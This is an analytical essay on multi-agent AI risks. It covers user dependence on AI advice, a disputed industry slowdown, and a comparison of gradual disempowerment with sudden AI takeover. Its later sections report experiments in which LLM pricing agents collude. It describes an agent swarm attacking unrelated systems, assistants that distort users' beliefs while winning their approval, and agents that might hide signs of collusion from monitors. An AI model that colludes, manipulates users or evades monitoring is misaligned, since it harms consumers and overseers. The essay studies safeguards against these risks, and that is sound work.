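Such advice removes ignorance but not conflicts of interest. Even a perfectly loyal adviser may honestly tell a company not to slow down while its rivals speed up. Defenders of AI advice can reply that agents could also make agreements easier, by negotiating with little effort and checking that everyone complies. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. The disagreement is about whether agents would improve bargaining before people lost their bargaining power.

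AI advice also helps only if people keep using their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classification covered three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would let the assistant decide what was right, and that the user would hand over personal decisions and actions. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

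Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might confirm a delusion or invent facts, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, but under 1% of those on software. There were signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and that they had taken actions out of line with their own values in 0.018%.

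These figures could be too low or too high. The researchers could not see what users did after a conversation ended, so they probably missed some harm. But most of the figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and the researchers did not compare users with people who ask a friend or a fortune-teller what to do. The classifier was within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still often confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

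Users' reactions are more worrying than the rates. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. A company that trains its models to win immediate approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement. However, the study measures harm to individuals, and a search for extreme conversations could easily miss a slight political slant in millions of ordinary answers, which might matter more to an election.

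### Would they be able to act together?

People who notice a problem may still be unable to stop it. Suppose two AI companies would both prefer to slow down, but either would lose customers if it did so alone. Like the two television shops, each does better by competing, whatever the other does. They could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because a joint decision to hold back better products can harm customers, just as price fixing does.

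AI companies ran into this difficulty in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development after an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. The essay promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuous access, which it could do alone. It also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and warned that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

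AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The American government was suspicious of the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their position. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. But another senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

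Senators had already tried to add a narrower antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies also faced a risk from private lawsuits, and by 21 September one claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had already made an illegal agreement to slow down, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

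Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal equally to companies worried about safety and companies that only want to stay ahead. The antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption too. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance instead, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan.

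The episode shows how hard it is for competitors to coordinate, even when several of their leaders publicly say they want to. It is weaker evidence that governments cannot act. A law that set the same limits for every company would not require the companies to agree with each other, so they would need no exemption. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to make AI safe. A few months is also too short to judge Congress. But the companies were responding to a specific incident and a danger they thought could be months away. Gradual disempowerment might involve neither, so agreement could be harder to reach, although there would be more time for it.

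### Sudden takeovers and seizures of power

Gradual disempowerment is one of three ways in which people might lose control, and they rest on different assumptions:

| | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden AI takeover | Seizure of power by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour of AI systems** | Can follow instructions throughout | Pursue goals that people did not give them | Obey the people seizing power |
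| **Who intends the result** | Possibly nobody | The AI systems | A small group, such as officials or company leaders |
| **What makes it possible** | Competition to hand over work and decisions | AI able to defeat human resistance | AI able to replace soldiers and staff who might refuse |
| **Main obstacle** | People act together while they still have leverage | People detect disobedience or keep the systems contained | Other people and institutions keep enough power to resist |

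Making AI obedient would prevent a takeover by AI but could make it easier for people to seize power. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 accomplices, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI replaces all but ten of the accomplices, the chance rises to about 90%.

A gradual loss of control could also lead to a sudden seizure of power, or follow from one. A country that gradually handed its power grid and armed forces to AI would give a disobedient system, or a president who wanted to stay in office, much of the means to seize control. If a small group did seize power, it could abolish the elections that might have corrected a slower loss of influence. Its members might then lose control themselves, because they would still compete with rival governments and feel the same pressure to leave decisions to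 faster systems.

Measures against one danger can increase another. A joint slowdown by the leading AI companies could allow more time to prevent a sudden takeover. But if the companies set the terms themselves, a few executives would decide how fast the technology developed and who could catch up.

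## Which safeguards act on the whole system?

Even if AI companies agreed to slow down, the agents already in use would keep trading with one another. Safeguards for the whole system change the rules under which agents interact, for example by making collusion less profitable or by halting trade during a crash. Different failures need different measures, because a trading halt doesn't fix a price that stays too high for a year, and a fine comes too late to stop a crash.

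### Instructions and penalties against collusion

Telling pricing agents not to collude costs almost nothing. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two stronger measures. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Both agents got the profit prompt, the wording that had produced the higher prices. Garra ran each set-up seven times and averaged the last 50 of 300 rounds:

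| Measure | Average price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Damages that grow with overcharging | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | Below competitive | 0 of 7 |

Under the damages rule, a program set a probability of detection each round based on the gap between the average price and the competitive price. It multiplied this probability by a seller's accumulated overcharges and deducted the result from the seller's profit. With a probability of 5% and accumulated overcharges of 200, a seller would lose 10 that round. The design follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge reduce a cartel's eventual price, while a fixed fine leaves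 it unchanged. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their notes did not clearly show that they had noticed a regulator.

A real authority would struggle to copy this rule because it would need to know the competitive price. If it guessed too low, it would punish a shop for having high costs. The third seller picked random prices around 1.47, and the two agents' prices ended below even the new competitive price of 1.38. But somebody would have to stock and run that shop, and such low prices might drive other sellers out. Seven runs with one model are also too few to establish the size of these effects.

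Changing the prompt lowered prices more than the damages did. With the sales prompt, which reminds agents that lower prices sell more, the average price was 1.40 without any regulation. But two sellers earn less when both use this prompt, so an authority could not count on both choosing it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a written ban reduced collusion only a little, and enforcement reduced it much more. AI models ran two firms that chose how much of two goods to produce, and the firms could collude by each leaving one good to the other. Six pairings of models played 15 times under each set of rules. The firms severely divided the market in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with a ban in the prompt, and 6% with enforcement. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it.

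The enforcement program published its rules in advance and checked for signs such as one firm making nearly all of one good. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm as a last step. Firms that went back to competing earned credits against their fines. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The rules therefore worked through frequent punishment, since the threat alone did not make firms compete from the start.

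Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that a penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. If dividing the market earns an extra 100 a round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least 400.

The experiment may overstate how much customers would gain. The enforcement program and the collusion score both relied on concentration and specialisation, so agents could improve their score by avoiding that pattern without competing harder. The firms also received notices on how to regain good standing, so the effects of the fines and the advice are hard to separate. Still, both experiments found that taking profit away works better than a warning or a ban.

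### Data, variety and platform rules

Bichler and colleagues found that limiting what agents know about their rivals can also lower prices. But shoppers need public prices, and a seller's agent can read whatever a shopper can. A rule would therefore have to restrict what information sellers give their agents, which is hard to check, and it would also stop an honest seller from deliberately undercutting a rival.

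Mixing models is a weak remedy for collusion. Pairing a large model with a small one hardly lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' tests. In the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues left without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, while identical pairs averaged 3.0.

Platforms have a stronger tool because they decide which sellers a shopper sees. In a 2023 study cited by Garra, the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated platforms that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. A cut then wins more customers, so the threat of retaliation by rivals is less likely to deter it. When the sellers used Q-learning algorithms, shoppers could gain, but sometimes only if the platform took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally. A platform that takes a percentage of every sale may also have little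 incentive to lower prices.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that platforms watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved. It also suggests reading agents' reasoning for signs of collusion, but warns against training agents to avoid those signs, because they might then collude without leaving any. Sellers profit from collusion, so the platform would have to make monitoring compulsory. It would also need to rule out innocent causes, since a rise in wholesale costs can push every price up at once.

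### Halts, price bands and kill switches

Stock exchanges have several ways to interrupt a cascade, including pausing all trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. They do the same if the fall reaches 13%, and they close for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The pause gives investors time to check the news and find money to buy.

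A price band protects a single share. For most large American companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes, and exchanges reject trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. American regulators introduced these bands after the crash of May 2010, when Accenture's share price fell to one cent. A 5% band would have blocked the first trades in Accenture below about $38.

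A position limit caps how much of an asset one trader may hold, so that no single forced sale is too large for the market. It offers little protection when a hundred funds each stay under the limit but follow the same selling rule. A kill switch cancels one firm's orders and blocks new ones. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that it did not enforce, and a kill switch linked to that limit could have ended the firm's failure early.

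A trading halt can also speed up a fall in prices. Suppose trading stops if the price falls to 93, and it is now 94. A fund that needs cash today will sell immediately to avoid getting locked in, and its sale may push the price to 93. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within minutes, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

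China's two limits were two percentage points apart, whereas America's 7% and 13% limits are six apart. American shares hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and the central bank was supporting markets in the same weeks.

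Agents could make the magnet effect worse, because each can calculate the distance to a known limit and sell within milliseconds. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend secret triggers for halts that protect a resource that agents share. But owners cannot plan for a rule they don't know, and agents may work the rule out from past halts. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, the published penalties worked partly because firms knew what to avoid.

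### Stopping agents that act in many markets

A halt on one exchange leaves an agent free to sell elsewhere, as one portfolio insurance client did in 1987 by switching from selling futures to selling shares. An authority could stop the agent instead of the market. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose doing this in stages. The system would first raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act, and as a last resort pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood the cause. They add that stopping an agent means tracking everything it has delegated. An agent told to sell a portfolio may have passed parts of the job to five others, which would keep working after it was stopped.

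It is unclear who could order such a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a switch is only a device, while stopping is "a legal and institutional practice" that needs authority, triggers and review. An exchange can halt trading because it runs the market, but nobody runs the open internet, where agents may move between shops, banks and exchanges in several countries.

A model supplier comes closest to being able to act on the whole system, since it could cut off every agent that uses its model. But that would also stop agents that order medicines for hospitals, and it could leave trades half finished. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares in London to sell immediately in New York. If the supplier cuts it off between the two trades, its owner is left with shares it never meant to keep. Thousands of owners in that position might all sell when service resumes.

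Slowing agents down is less drastic. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting trade, but delays also hold back buyers who might steady the price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent, ten requests would cost a household one cent, while ten million would cost a program's owner $10,000. The tax would discourage mass requests, such as an assistant trying to reserve every table in town.

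Delays and halts do not remove a fault that all agents share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models this mathematically. Dividing agents into groups and making them less alike hinders a fault's spread from one agent to the next. But only preventing the fault, or ending the agents' dependence on the same thing, reduces the risk that it hits all of them at once.

### Identity, records and liability

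When shopping agents ordered every television twice, the two retailers could not tell that both orders came from the same household. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner, who would also be responsible for any agents that agent created. This would make it harder for one owner to pose as hundreds of independent buyers. A limited version already exists. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. But firms may find it hard to switch suppliers if large technology companies adopt incompatible identity systems.

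Identifying agents is of little use without records of what they did. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign a log of its agents' actions and that a shared identity system link the logs. A signature commits the firm to its log and makes later changes visible, but it does not prove that the log is true.

In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A final confirmation would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel the deal. Records would only have helped the company find out what went wrong.

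Liability rules determine who pays when an agent causes a loss. A United Nations model law on automated contracts, which Reed and colleagues discuss, binds users to the deals their systems make unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop could normally hold a household to its agent's order for two televisions, but perhaps not to one for 2,000. Claims for other kinds of harm are harder, because liability usually depends on whether the owner could foresee the harm and took precautions. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible but make developers and other suppliers answer for the risks they control.

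Liability works better for one agent's bad purchase than for a cascade, where perhaps no owner has done anything wrong. For example, 10,000 agents could each sell $5,000 of shares for sensible reasons and together sell $50 million. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents doing risky work put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. A deposit would help when an owner can't pay, but the overseer would still have to find someone at fault.

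### Testing agents together

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test market in which competing firms enter their own agents and see the results. A firm that cannot persuade others to take part could test its agent against copies of itself, but this can miss faults that arise between different models, such as the clash between models that had learned different countries' driving rules.

In a test market, unlike a real one, the designers know the competitive price, so a regulator could see whether two firms' agents drift above it before the agents sell to real shoppers. The firms could still change their prompts after the test, and the difference between the profit and sales prompts shows how much that can matter. The Bank of England's simulations of trading agents, which Breeden described, are an early official step toward such tests. Reid and colleagues still consider long tests with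 agents from many firms an open research problem.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes containing failures in a "sandbox" by limiting the links between agents' markets and the human economy. Agents might trade in their own currency, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose the agents' owners could together convert only $10 million a day. If prices inside the sandbox collapsed, at most that much could move into or out of ordinary markets each day, which would give people time to find the cause. But the owners would still have lost money and might sell other assets to cover the loss.

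Giving every user the same amount of the currency could also make bargaining fairer, because their agents could bid on equal terms for scarce resources such as computing power. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent might still bid better, and in Project Deal, Claude agents made unequal deals even though everyone started with $100.

A sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could not buy anything for anyone. Every link that makes it useful can also let problems spread outside it, and competition would push firms to add links. If ten platforms let agents buy real goods only through a slow, supervised gateway and an eleventh let them buy instantly, many customers would choose the eleventh. Tomašev and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is, and that changing it requires collective action.

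The objection is strong for shopping and share trading, where agents already use ordinary money and an authority would have to remove links that customers like. A sandbox is more realistic for testing, or for a system with one operator, such as agents that balance supply and demand on a power grid.

### Keeping people's influence

Gradual disempowerment may happen without a crash to halt or an offence to punish, so the first task is to detect it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Measurements so far have been narrower. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, tracks how people use Claude. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. *Who's in Charge?* measured signs that users were giving up their own judgement,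 but distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would combine the amount of culture people produce, their control over what others see, the share of their social time spent with other people, and the variety of AI-made culture. The control measure would count only decisions where a person can overrule the algorithm and does so often enough. A company could meet that test by having people make pointless corrections. Variety is also a doubtful sign of human influence, because AI systems could produce very diverse films and songs that no person helped choose.

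Wider ownership of capital would give people an income if wages disappeared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that, by default, few people would own much capital. Assets in people's own names are harder to take away than payments from the state, which are easy to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. A US law passed in July 2025 provides $1,000 in an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% growth a year, that becomes only about $2,400 by age 18. The accounts hold index funds, whose managers usually cast the shareholder votes, so the accounts give their owners some income but almost no control over companies.

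Lawmakers can also reserve decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Reed and colleagues warn more generally that people asked to approve an AI's suggestions may stop judging for themselves and simply sign. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason firms have to get around it.

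In *Position*, a version of their argument written for a 2025 machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues state that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual human disempowerment. The measures built since then are not such a plan, because none covers much more than a single product or decision.

### Remedies that work against each other

Using more models limits the damage from one supplier's faulty update, but it makes oversight harder. A regulator testing every pair of models, including each model with a copy of itself, would need six tests for three models and 55 for ten, and would have to repeat many of the 55 after each update.

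To trace a cascade, an investigator needs one log of many firms' orders, stock and prices, but the same log would help competing sellers collude. Pooling private data led to lawsuits against RealPage. Whoever keeps the log would have to hide it from the sellers' pricing agents.

Human approval can slow a cascade, because an agent that has to wait for its owner cannot sell within a second. But if a shop's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and each takes a minute to check, the shop needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring approval only above a threshold. Checking only purchases above $500, for example, might cut the work to two hours a day. However, a cascade can consist of decisions that fall below the threshold. With a $500 threshold on share sales, 100,000 household agents could each sell $400 of shares, or $40 million in total,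 without anyone having to approve a sale.

Owners who insist on approval may also lose customers to cheaper and faster rivals. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful firms charge more. That works if the buyer benefits from the extra care, but when a check prevents a crash, most of the benefit goes to people outside the sale. A law requiring the same checks of every firm would remove the disadvantage within one country, though that country's firms could still lose business to faster rivals abroad.
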